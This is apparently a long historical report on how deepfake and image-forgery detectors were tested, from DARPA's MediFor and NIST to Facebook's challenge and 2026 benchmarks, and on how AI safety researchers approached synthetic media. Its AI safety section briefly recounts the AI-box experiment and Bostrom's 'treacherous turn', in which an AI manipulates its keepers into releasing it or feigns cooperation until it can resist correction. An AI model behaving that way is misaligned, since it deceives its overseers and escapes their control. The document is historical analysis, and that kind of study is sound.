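The best image AUC fell from 0.83 in 2018 to 0.81 in 2020, but detection may still have improved. NIST made a new test each year, and the number of journals behind the main image test rose from 758 to 2,536. The teams and their software also changed. A score of 0.81 on a harder test can represent progress, but measuring how much harder the test was would require running the same detectors on both.

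New detectors' scores on an old test can also mislead, because NIST released the answers after each test. Developers could train on them, so a high score might reflect memorization. Scores on images that NIST kept sequestered are better evidence. On that part of the 2017 data, the best AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after teams could study the open part. The detectors had clearly improved, at least on the kinds of edit in that year's test.

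Nataraj, Goebel and colleagues (2021), in *Holistic Image Manipulation Detection using Pixel Cooccurrence Matrices*, described the detector with the best 2020 score on the full set. For each of the three colours, it counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels, once for horizontal neighbours and once for vertical ones. A neural network learns to recognise altered pictures from the resulting six 256-by-256 tables. The detector had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back pictures from the development data MediFor gave its teams. On the new test it reached 0.77, or 0.81 when its developers added earlier years' test pictures to the training data.

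Nataraj and colleagues also broke the score down by type of edit. The AUC was 0.94 for pictures whose overall brightness range had changed, 0.93 for pictures that had gone through social media processing, and only 0.73 for splices. They suggested that pasting in an object may barely change the statistics of the whole picture. The low score for splices matters because a propagandist is much more likely to add a missile or a crowd than to adjust the brightness.

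NIST scored 82 image detection systems in 2020, and one team alone had submitted 27 in 2018. The best score of a year is the highest of many on one set of pictures, so it will tend to be a little too high, partly because luck helps decide the winner.

### A million images

DARPA wanted software that could check pictures in bulk, so the detectors should be judged by how they would perform on a large collection with few fakes. The best result on all items in 2018 was a detection rate of 47% at 5% false alarms. In 2020, the system with the highest AUC had the same rate on the items it answered. Suppose a detector with these rates receives a million images, of which 1,000 are fake. It catches about 470 fakes and misses 530. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 genuine images, which is about 50,000. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At five minutes per flagged image, an analyst would need about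 4,200 hours to check them all, or two years of full-time work.

The same detector would look much better in NIST's tests, where altered images were common:

| Collection | Altered images | Genuine images | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | 3,263 | 14,143 | 1,534 | 707 | 68% |
| 2020 test | 13,623 | 6,124 | 6,403 | 306 | 95% |
| A million images from the internet | 1,000 | 999,000 | 470 | 49,950 | 0.9% |

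The detector's two rates are the same in every row. For half of its flags to be correct in the last row, it would have to still catch 47% of the fakes while wrongly flagging at most about one genuine image in 2,100, instead of one in 20. NIST's main measures were the AUC and the detection rate at 5% false alarms, and neither shows how a detector would perform at such a strict threshold.

Farid told the workshop that even 99% accuracy would be terrible, because one fake video in 100 would get through. False alarms would be a bigger problem if only 1,000 of a million images were fake. A detector that was right about 99% of both fake and genuine images would miss ten fakes but flag nearly 10,000 genuine images.

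The example is generous in assuming that the other 999,000 images are untouched. NIST's tests counted cropping, resizing, blurring and passing a picture through a social network as manipulation, though people routinely do these things to ordinary photographs. The genuine test pictures were originals whose history the testers knew, so signs of a social network's processing were a clue that a picture belonged to the altered group. That probably explains part of the high scores on such pictures. On the internet, a detector that relied on this clue would flag most pictures. It would often be right that a picture had changed, but it could not identify which changes were meant to deceive.

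Turek compared the tools to spam filters and proposed that analysts start with the pictures that had the lowest integrity scores. A spam filter has an easier task, because a large share of email is spam. The MediFor detectors were better suited to helping an analyst who already had a reason for suspicion than to scanning the internet. If half of 1,000 doubtful pictures are fake, the same detector catches 235 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flags 25 genuine pictures, so about nine flags in ten are correct. It would miss the other 265 fakes, so the analyst could not assume that an unflagged picture was genuine.

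### After MediFor

The April 2020 test was MediFor's last. DARPA had already started a successor, SemaFor. At its launch, Turek (2019) described existing detectors' robustness to different manipulation methods as "Fragile" in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*.

NIST continued its own tests as the Open Media Forensics Challenge, or OpenMFC, which anyone in the world could enter for free. MediFor's later tests had required teams to deliver packaged software to run on DARPA's computers, which kept most outsiders away. OpenMFC participants ran their own software and uploaded the results to a website, which ranked them immediately. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021*, reported that 59 participants registered and 224 researchers received the data in the first round.

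Outside teams did poorly. OpenMFC reused the 2019 image test, on which the best MediFor team had reached an AUC of 0.87, and the best outside team reached 0.62. On the 2018 GAN images, the best outside score was 0.69, compared with 0.79 in the original test. Guan and colleagues pointed out that public researchers had little time and no extra funding for the work, and had trouble collecting enough training data. MediFor had funded its teams for four years. The gap also suggests that MediFor's published methods were not easy for others to reproduce.

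One former MediFor team's results showed the danger of reusing a test. Its detector scored 0.81 on the 2019 images without having trained on them. After NIST released the answers, the team trained on those images and scored 0.99. Guan and colleagues used the result to argue that a neutral organisation should run the tests, because developers' evaluations of their own systems are less convincing. They also wrote that tests must keep up with new editing tools, but OpenMFC kept using the 2019 images for its main test.

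NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* website now has a notice that the evaluation has finished. The last workshop on its schedule took place in November 2023. Five of its nine leaderboards have no entries. The score of 0.99 still ranks first on the main image leaderboard, with no note that the detector was trained on the test data. The best deepfake video entry, from June 2024, has an AUC of 0.82 on a test set of 118 videos from 2018.

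## FaceForensics++ and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

In late 2017, Reddit users began sharing face-swap videos that anyone with a home computer and a good graphics card could make, and several versions of the software were soon free to download. The videos drew in researchers from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Some of them already built programs that altered faces, for uses such as film dubbing. The researchers applied their field's usual methods to detection by releasing large public datasets, training neural networks on them instead of designing tests by hand, and ranking the results on leaderboards.

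The Reddit software trains one encoder network, which compresses pictures of two people's faces into short codes, and a decoder network for each person, which rebuilds that person's face from a code. The encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns what one person looks like. To make a fake, the user puts a frame of person A through the encoder and then through person B's decoder. This produces B's face in A's pose, and the software blends that face into the original frame.

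### FaceForensics++

*FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that became a standard benchmark. The researchers collected 1,000 YouTube videos in which the face was nearly front-facing and uncovered, because the editing programs failed on other footage. They altered the videos with four methods. DeepFakes, the method from Reddit, and FaceSwap, which uses conventional 3D graphics, replace one person's face with another's. Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the person's identity but change their expression to match someone else's.

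This produced 4,000 fake videos containing over 1.8 million altered images. The largest earlier collection, which NIST had released, had about 50,000 forged images but only around 500 forged videos. Because social networks compress what people upload, Rössler and colleagues also made a lightly and a heavily compressed copy of every video. They then measured how often people and programs correctly judged single frames:

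| Judge | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 people, mostly computer science students | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |
| Hand-designed pixel statistics | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |

The hand-designed statistics came from Jessica Fridrich's work on finding hidden messages in images, and a detector based on them had won the IEEE Image Forensics Challenge in 2013. Under heavy compression, that detector did little better than guessing. XceptionNet, a neural network first trained to recognise everyday objects, did much better after further training on the fakes. Results like these help explain why learned detectors replaced hand-designed ones.

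Rössler and colleagues also set up a public contest with 1,000 new images, resized and compressed in ways unknown to entrants. They kept the answers on their own server and let each entrant submit only once every two weeks. XceptionNet scored 70.1%. It caught between 81% and 96% of the fakes, depending on the method, but recognised only 52.4% of the genuine images, partly because it labelled an image fake whenever it failed to find a face.

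Justus Thies and Matthias Nießner, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create both Face2Face and NeuralTextures. Their involvement made the test harder, because an outside team would have struggled to run software as new as NeuralTextures on 1,000 videos. In an earlier version of the paper, which used only the other three methods, Rössler and colleagues reported 85.5% accuracy for XceptionNet under heavy compression. Accuracy fell to 81.0% when they added NeuralTextures. Human judges did worse than guessing on NeuralTextures fakes, except under heavy compression.

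The overlap also shaped the data in less helpful ways. Half the fakes show altered expressions, although most deepfakes posted online were face swaps. The detector relied on the Face2Face software to track faces, so it worked best on footage that suited the forgery tools.

Other authors came from media forensics, including Luisa Verdoliva, who wrote a 2020 survey of the field. DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Google each funded part of the work.

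### Facebook's challenge

In September 2019 Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft, eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. The challenge offered $1 million in prizes to give researchers a stronger incentive to work on detection. That October, Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues released a first batch of about 5,000 videos, described in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019).

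Nobody had asked the people in the FaceForensics++ videos for permission, but for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook hired 3,426 actors who agreed to let it alter their faces. It filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting or make-up, because a deepfake might target a private person as well as a celebrity. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that they had time to use only 960 of the actors. The dataset had 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 were fake. Most of the fakes came from the encoder-decoder method, which needs a new model for each pair of faces. Training 6,683 of these models took 18 years of computing time, spread over more than 800 graphics processors.

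Entrants trained their programs on 119,154 clips and could check their progress on a public leaderboard, which scored them on another 4,000. The prizes depended on a further 10,000 videos, half of them new clips of the actors and half taken from the internet. This test was sequestered, meaning that entrants submitted their code and never saw the videos. In both tests, the organisers added blur, overlaid text or similar changes to most of the actors' clips, but not to the training clips.

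Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) counted 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models. Dolhansky and colleagues call the 2,114 teams, so more people may have taken part. The best accuracy on the public leaderboard was 82.56%. A different model, by Selim Seferbekov, won on the hidden videos with 65.18%. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) reports that the public leader got only about 57% of the hidden videos right and dropped to 905th place. The two winning scores were easily confused. Engadget quoted Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, as saying that "the winning models were 82 percent accurate".

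The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Lower is better, and a program that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake scores 0.693. The five winners did very differently on the two halves of the hidden test:

| Final place | Team | Place on public leaderboard | Log loss, actors' clips | Log loss, internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
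| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

A program that always gave the right answer a probability of 82% would have a log loss of 0.198, and one that always gave it only 52% would have a log loss of 0.661. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the actors' clips, but on the internet videos it would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Seferbekov's 65.18% accuracy is probably for the internet videos alone, as Leibowicz and colleagues present it, because a program that did so well on the actors' clips should have been more accurate over both halves.

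Dolhansky and colleagues were more positive, concluding that training on the actors' clips helps with real deepfakes. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.734. Their conclusion is fair, though limited. The programs ranked videos better than they estimated probabilities, and a ranking can help an expert decide what to examine first.

Such a detector is much less useful to a platform, where false alarms would far outnumber the few fakes it caught, as they would have with DARPA's detectors. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake, and they proposed a measure that multiplies the number of false alarms to account for this. The organisers did not rank entries by this measure because its values were tiny and noisy.

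None of the top entries used traditional forensic methods such as sensor fingerprints. Meta AI suggested that either these methods don't help with the task or few entrants used them. The second explanation is plausible, since the prize money attracted machine learning specialists, and the winners had all adapted networks built for general image recognition. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* found few if any useful insights in the results. But the hidden test had revealed a serious weakness that did not show on the public leaderboard.

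### Why detectors fail on new fakes

A neural network trained to separate fake videos from genuine ones will use any difference that distinguishes them in its training data. In FaceForensics++ every fake has an altered face blended into a real frame, so the network can succeed by finding the join, which a video generated entirely from a text prompt doesn't have. Rössler and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem. Every DeepFakes video went through the same finishing steps and carried similar traces, while NeuralTextures trained a new model for each video, which varied the traces and made them harder to learn. A network can also learn features unrelated to forgery, such as the faces of the few dozen people in a small dataset.

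The effect shows up when researchers test a detector on another group's data. The detector in *Unveiling Deepfakes* (2026) had an AUC of 0.990 on FaceForensics++ but 0.735 on Facebook's dataset. Newer methods have narrowed the gap, and *LOGER* (2026) reached 0.903 on Facebook's data without training on it. But Facebook released only the half of the hidden test set that featured actors. Later scores on "DFDC" therefore don't cover the internet videos that the original entrants did badly on, and they can't be compared with the entrants' 0.734.

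Compression also makes detection harder. The best systems in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* started from large pretrained networks and were trained on deliberately degraded images. *LOGER* had an AUC of 0.92 on that contest's validation images, while general-purpose chatbots scored between 0.43 and 0.56. Training on more kinds of damage and fakes clearly helps, but only with the kinds that developers thought to include.

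### Tests on current fakes

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is the most detailed test of detectors on fakes that people actually circulated. The material came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used, and included 45 hours of video and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Detectors did poorly on audio, images and video. Three open-source video detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 on the data in their original papers but 0.55 on this collection, and three image detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The paper reports a 50% fall for video, although the scores in its table imply about 41%.

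Commercial products did better, with the best reaching 78% accuracy on video and 82% on images. An open-source video detector reached 75% after further training on part of the new collection, which suggests that the companies' main advantage was better data. The paper estimated human analysts' accuracy at 90% or more, but based this on how often the people labelling the collection agreed with each other. These labellers could search the web for the original footage, which the detectors could not do. The collection is also harder than a random sample, because users often submitted items they could not judge themselves.

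The errors are consistent with detectors overfitting to their training data. Two of the video detectors were 21 percentage points less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, though further training shrank the gap to about 5 points. Accuracy fell 31 points on videos that mixed real and fake faces. Even after the extra training, detectors did 35 points worse on videos where someone had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face.

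Later tests have found the same weakness. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media, and some government-developed detectors had a lower AUC than a dummy model. The paper attributes this to their being built for particular kinds of fake under controlled conditions. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) collected more than 50,000 clips, including videos from TikTok and YouTube, and reported that detectors scoring up to 99.6% on FaceForensics++ performed far worse on them.

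Fully generated video is especially difficult to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors set to flag 5% of genuine videos. On average, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging videos at random would have caught 5%. Their rankings on this test correlated only weakly (0.26) with their rankings on an older public test. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) used 10,000 videos and imitated the compression that repeated reposting causes. No detector caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%.

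*DF26* (2026) found that videos generated from a starting image were harder for both detectors and people to identify than those generated from text alone. These three tests used videos that researchers had prepared, and they mostly ran detectors as their developers had released them. The results therefore show how exposed users are between the arrival of a new generator and the next detector update. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues for updating detectors continuously, which would shorten that period but not remove it.

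### One score or a record of edits

The public contests were easy to enter. Anyone could download the data and see within days how their idea compared with others. Facebook's contest drew 2,114 entrants, while 25 teams took part in the 2018 tests of DARPA's Media Forensics program. But the contests produced narrower knowledge than DARPA's tests, where edit logs let testers see which kinds of edit a detector handled badly.

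Facebook could do something similar for its own clips, and found, for instance, that a flower-crown filter reduced the programs' accuracy more than a dog-face filter that covered the nose and mouth. It had no editing history for the internet videos, so it could measure the programs' failures there but could not tell which kinds of forgery had caused them. Forgeries made for a test can come with a record of edits, but real ones do not, so a good test programme needs both kinds.

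Entrants judged by a single score also have an incentive to optimize for that score. AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?* describes a later contest on fairness in deepfake detection in which teams could get a perfect fairness score by calling every image fake. The DARPA program avoided some of this problem by scoring several tasks separately.

Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, argue that the contest datasets had "a lot of depth but little breadth", with huge numbers of fakes from a few generators. Their benchmark has only 250 images from each of 43 image generators and 10 clips from each of 27 video and deepfake generators. This is too little data to train a detector, but it covers far more of the tools a forger might use.

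### Who should have detectors

The Partnership on AI helped design the scoring and entry rules of Facebook's challenge. In *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Leibowicz, 2020), it recommended giving journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups outside the largest technology companies better access to detection tools, while keeping those tools from people making malicious fakes.

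These aims conflict, as Leibowicz and colleagues explained the following year. If developers publish a trained detector, a forger can use it to train a generator that fools it. Even a detector that only answers queries is at risk. If it is right 99.9% of the time, a forger who submits slightly different copies of a fake will need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one through, assuming each copy has an independent chance. Near-identical copies probably get similar results, but a forger who can see the detector's scores can search much more efficiently. Publishing only the design, without the trained network, limits this attack to people with the data and skill to rebuild it.

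Leibowicz and colleagues recommended a middle level of exposure for detectors, accepting that too much secrecy would slow research and leave most defenders with outdated tools. Outsiders also need access to a detector to check its accuracy. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* reported that Schroepfer defended releasing Facebook's dataset by arguing that a decent starting point for everyone mattered more at that stage than the risk of attacks. Three universities found ways to trick the winning programs before Facebook released them. Facebook had a separate detector for its own site.

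Secrecy is mainly useful for protecting a detector that already works. Most entrants' detectors failed on the internet videos in Facebook's hidden test, even though those videos were not designed to evade detection. The fakes in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also fooled detectors that few of the people who made the fakes had probably ever tried. This suggests that the more urgent problem is that detectors don't generalise, and sharing varied training data helps with that. The case for secrecy will become stronger if detectors improve enough for forgers to bother testing against them. Keeping test videos secret, by contrast, hinders researchers little because they can still share their training data and methods.

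Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) warned in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* that restricting access would leave the best tools with large companies, while journalists and courts, especially in poorer countries, got the ones that forgers could most easily study. They suggested that trusted organisations vet and train users, and that reporters without access be able to send suspicious files to a group that has it. They left it to further workshops to settle whom to trust.

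Several projects now partly restrict access or use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* gives its data only to people who can show they work on detection or at a research institution. TrueMedia, now at Georgetown University, publishes its methods but asks users to request access to its test version. Roca and colleagues let anyone download their benchmark for non-commercial use but forbid training on it. Because they can't enforce that rule, they advise organisations buying a detector not to judge it by its score on the benchmark.

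## How AI safety researchers took up synthetic media, 2016 to 2019

While forensic and biometrics researchers were testing detectors, AI safety researchers mostly wrote about machines that escape human control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that increasingly capable machines would dominate people. AI safety researchers turned to forged video and audio in 2017 and 2018. They came to the subject through computer security and the study of dangerous technologies, and made little use of the fields that had studied forgery for a decade or more.

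### Deceptive machines and human forgers

AI safety researchers were already concerned with deception, but with deception by the AI itself. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, played an AI that was locked away and could communicate only by text chat. Twice that year he persuaded the volunteer playing its guard to let it out. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the field to wide attention. He listed social manipulation among the powers a very capable AI might have, which it could use to talk its keepers into releasing it or to persuade governments to adopt a policy. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction.

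An AI could use a forged video for any of this, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on forgery. The danger he described comes from a conflict between the machine's goals and those of its makers. A face-swapping program has no goals of its own and does what its user wants, so the harm comes from the user. Making AI systems more obedient would therefore do nothing to stop a forger, and might give the forger a more dependable tool.

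The field's first research agendas had the same focus. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They drafted the paper with input from attendees of a 2015 conference, and it was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. The agenda was broad, covering unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Russell and colleagues also expected attackers to use machine learning in cyberattacks, the closest they came to discussing forgers. They gave no section to faked pictures or voices, although the first ASVspoof contest and DARPA's Media Forensics program (MediFor) both began in 2015.

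*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) dealt with accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes its definition of an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind but their system "produced harmful and unexpected results". A fake video of a politician taking a bribe does not fit this definition because, although harmful, it is what its maker expected. The 2016 paper did list "abuse", the use of machine learning to attack people, among several related topics outside its scope.

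A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), still used a similar definition. It described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at acting "in accordance with the operator's intentions". A voice-cloning program that does whatever a fraudster asks would meet the last of these criteria. Of the researchers surveyed, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but the two surveys defined the term differently.

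### A warning from national security

In July 2017 Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, published the essay *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy*. It begins with former FBI director James Comey telling a Senate committee that he hoped there were tapes of his disputed conversations. Allen argued that people could still safely assume a good-quality video of a soldier committing a war crime was real, but that AI would soon change this.

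That month Allen and Taniel Chan also published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* through Harvard's Belfer Center. They had written it for IARPA, the intelligence research agency that began its Odin programme on fake faces and fingers that same year. Allen and Chan examined how AI would affect military, information and economic superiority, and discussed forged audio and video under information. They expected forgeries to become good and cheap enough to threaten the trust that many institutions rely on. Like DARPA's program managers, they were mainly concerned with national security.

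It is debatable whether the July 2017 report counts as an AI safety document. Its subject was American security, and Allen did not work for an AI safety organisation. But IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the field's main research centres, and Allen soon joined people from that institute in writing a longer report, published in February 2018. If the 2017 report counts, it was the AI safety field's first substantial public warning about forged media; otherwise, the 2018 report was. Speech researchers had described an impostor using a synthetic voice, and measured how well the attack worked, years before either report.

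### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the longer report, grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Participants agreed not to reveal who had said what, so the public record doesn't show whether anyone raised forged video there, or who did.

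Of the 26 authors, 15 came from four organisations close to the centre of the AI safety field: the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. The others included two people from the security company Endgame, two from CNAS and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The workshop's 36 participants included specialists in drones, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons, but nobody from a media forensics or biometrics laboratory. The participant closest to those fields was probably Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer whose textbook has a chapter on biometrics.

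Brundage and colleagues described AI safety as a neighbouring literature about unintended harm, and set out to study intentional harm instead. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Forged media appear in two of their three security domains:

| Domain | Main subject | Forged media |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | hacking and tricking computer users | cloned voices, and chatbots that pose as someone the victim knows, perhaps on a video call |
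| Physical security | drones, robots and self-driving cars | none |
| Political security | surveillance, propaganda and deception | fake videos of leaders, and genuine recordings that people dismiss as fake |

Brundage and colleagues focused largely on the cost of an attack. AI can make an existing attack cheaper, so that more people can carry it out against more victims. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one person, takes skilled labour, but software that did the research and writing could send thousands of such messages. AI can also make new attacks possible. Most people can't imitate someone else's voice convincingly, so Brundage and colleagues counted voice cloning as a new threat. They saw no obvious reason why cloned speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording without a means of authentication. Image forensics researchers, by contrast,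 usually studied how to expose a finished forgery and seldom asked how many more forgeries a new tool would produce.

The political section includes a scenario in which realistic videos show state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Brundage and colleagues also expected people to find it easier to deny genuine evidence against them, and mentioned the recordings that had documented war crimes in Syria. US government lawyers had made a similar argument about images of child abuse 16 years earlier in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, which the report doesn't mention.

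Brundage and colleagues judged that recording and authentication technology "still has an edge over forgery technology". They may have been right about careful human viewers, since most fake videos at the time had visible flaws. But the best automatic detector in NIST's MediFor tests that year was not much better than guessing at finding altered videos.

Deepfakes appeared on Reddit while Brundage and colleagues were writing, and they added a paragraph about them. They saw the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, and thought Reddit and other websites had probably slowed the spread of the software by removing discussions of it. They noted that the early videos were clearly labelled as fictitious. The label would reassure someone worried about false evidence, but it did little for the women whose faces were used in pornographic videos, and the paragraph doesn't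 discuss the harm to them.

### Which forensic work the report cited

The report's roughly 210 references include four works on authenticating images and video or detecting forgeries: a 2017 evaluation of methods for detecting image forgery, a paper on video forgery from Luisa Verdoliva's group in Naples, a study of whether videos sent in by citizen journalists were filmed live, and PhotoProof, a cryptographic method for showing that an image has undergone only permitted edits. The report cites all four in a short passage on technical tools, which concludes that detecting misleading images was an unsolved problem.

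Brundage and colleagues cited nothing by Hany Farid or Jessica Fridrich, and nothing from ASVspoof or the research on presentation attacks. They cited three DARPA programs, on automated hacking, provably secure vehicle software and the safety of systems that keep learning, but not DARPA's MediFor, which was in its third year and was testing defences against the kind of political forgery they described.

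One of the four main recommendations in The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) was to import good practice from fields with more experience of technologies that have both good and harmful uses, chiefly computer security. The report particularly favoured red teaming, in which an organisation asks its own experts to attack it to expose weaknesses. An appendix raised the question of how to extend red teaming to political threats. MediFor had already shown one way to do this by running tests on specially commissioned forgeries.

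The other recommendations were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, and that more kinds of experts should join the discussion. The last recommendation would have brought in forensic researchers, but the report doesn't name them as a group to approach.

The most original proposals in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) were about publication. AI researchers usually shared their work freely, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues arranged the options on a scale, from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the algorithm, to a trained model with a tutorial. Each step makes the result easier for both honest researchers and criminals to reproduce. One example they gave of something that might be too risky to publish in full was software that imitates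 a particular person's voice, which a company called Lyrebird planned to sell.

They also discussed keeping a model on its owner's servers and giving customers remote access, so that the owner could limit how fast anyone used it and ban abusers. They recognised that this arrangement would concentrate power in a few companies, and that an outsider might still reconstruct the model by sending it many queries. Some workshop participants thought concentrated power was the greatest danger.

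### GPT-2

OpenAI tried some of these ideas on text a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs. At first the company published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the decision, names fake news, impersonating people in email and automating abusive social media posts as the uses the company feared. Miles Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI by then, helped write the report with Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who had also been at the Oxford workshop. Clark spoke to Congress about synthetic media that June.

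OpenAI released the model in four stages. Its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Model size | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | the first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | a trained detector and an updated report |

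The gaps between release stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. Sarah Kreps at Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the model. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Doubling the size at the last step added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead. The comparison shows that the final release added little risk of this kind, but it is less useful for judging the first decision to withhold, because people already found text from the smaller models fairly credible.

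### A detector for machine-written text

OpenAI built its detector by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. It was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of GPT-2. The detector needed around 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, more than most social media posts contain. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected that trend to continue. It did not think the detector was accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about the account that had posted the text.

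OpenAI had built both the generator and the detector, an arrangement that Evans and colleagues had criticised in speech research in 2013. The Middlebury Institute in California, one of OpenAI's partners, provided a harder test by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist extremist writing. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology, and detectors were much less accurate on it. Image and audio detectors are also less accurate on forgeries from unfamiliar tools.

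Media forensics researchers worked on images, video and audio, and had paid little attention to text. DARPA's MediFor program did not cover text. Its successor, SemaFor, did, but DARPA announced it in the summer of 2019, after OpenAI had released the first two versions of GPT-2. Machine-written text is therefore the clearest case in which an organisation from the AI safety field described a synthetic media threat and offered a way to measure a defence without following forensics researchers.

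### Was the caution overdone?

By November 2019 OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored online forums and seen people discuss harmful uses without carrying them out. That October, a Harvard student, Max Weiss, demonstrated how GPT-2 could be misused. He used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People he later surveyed did no better than chance at telling them from comments written by humans. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could discard them.

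Many machine learning researchers had objected to the staged release from the start. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing others from reproducing its work. Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, that the company should publish the model. He thought society had coped with Photoshop because everyone knew it existed, and that people would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way. He also argued that a well-funded government could build its own model, so secrecy mainly held back universities.

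In August 2019 two computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, showed that keeping the largest version of GPT-2 secret had only briefly delayed its replication. They built a copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing and put it online. They argued that defenders needed access to such models to build good detectors, and that others could easily do the same.

In practice, the delay lasted about six months. Little visible misuse in that period could mean either that the caution worked or that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. The months after August are more informative, because anyone could then download a full-size model and OpenAI still found little misuse. For this model, that favours the critics. But OpenAI could count only misuse that somebody noticed, and nobody noticed Weiss's comments until he reported them.

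The staged release had some justification even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous. A company that expects to build stronger models may want to practise on a weaker one, and the delay produced the partner studies, the sample outputs and the detector. The delay for outsiders was only a few months. The critics' strongest point was that OpenAI did most of the research into how people might misuse the model after deciding to withhold it.

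### Rules for publishing research

A few months after GPT-2's first release, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) took up a general question raised by the dispute. It examined how published research on synthetic audio, video, images and text could help someone do harm, and looked for practices to copy from other fields, such as biosecurity and computer security. Aviv Ovadya had been warning about forged media since before the word "deepfake" existed, and Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre that had helped organise the 2017 workshop.

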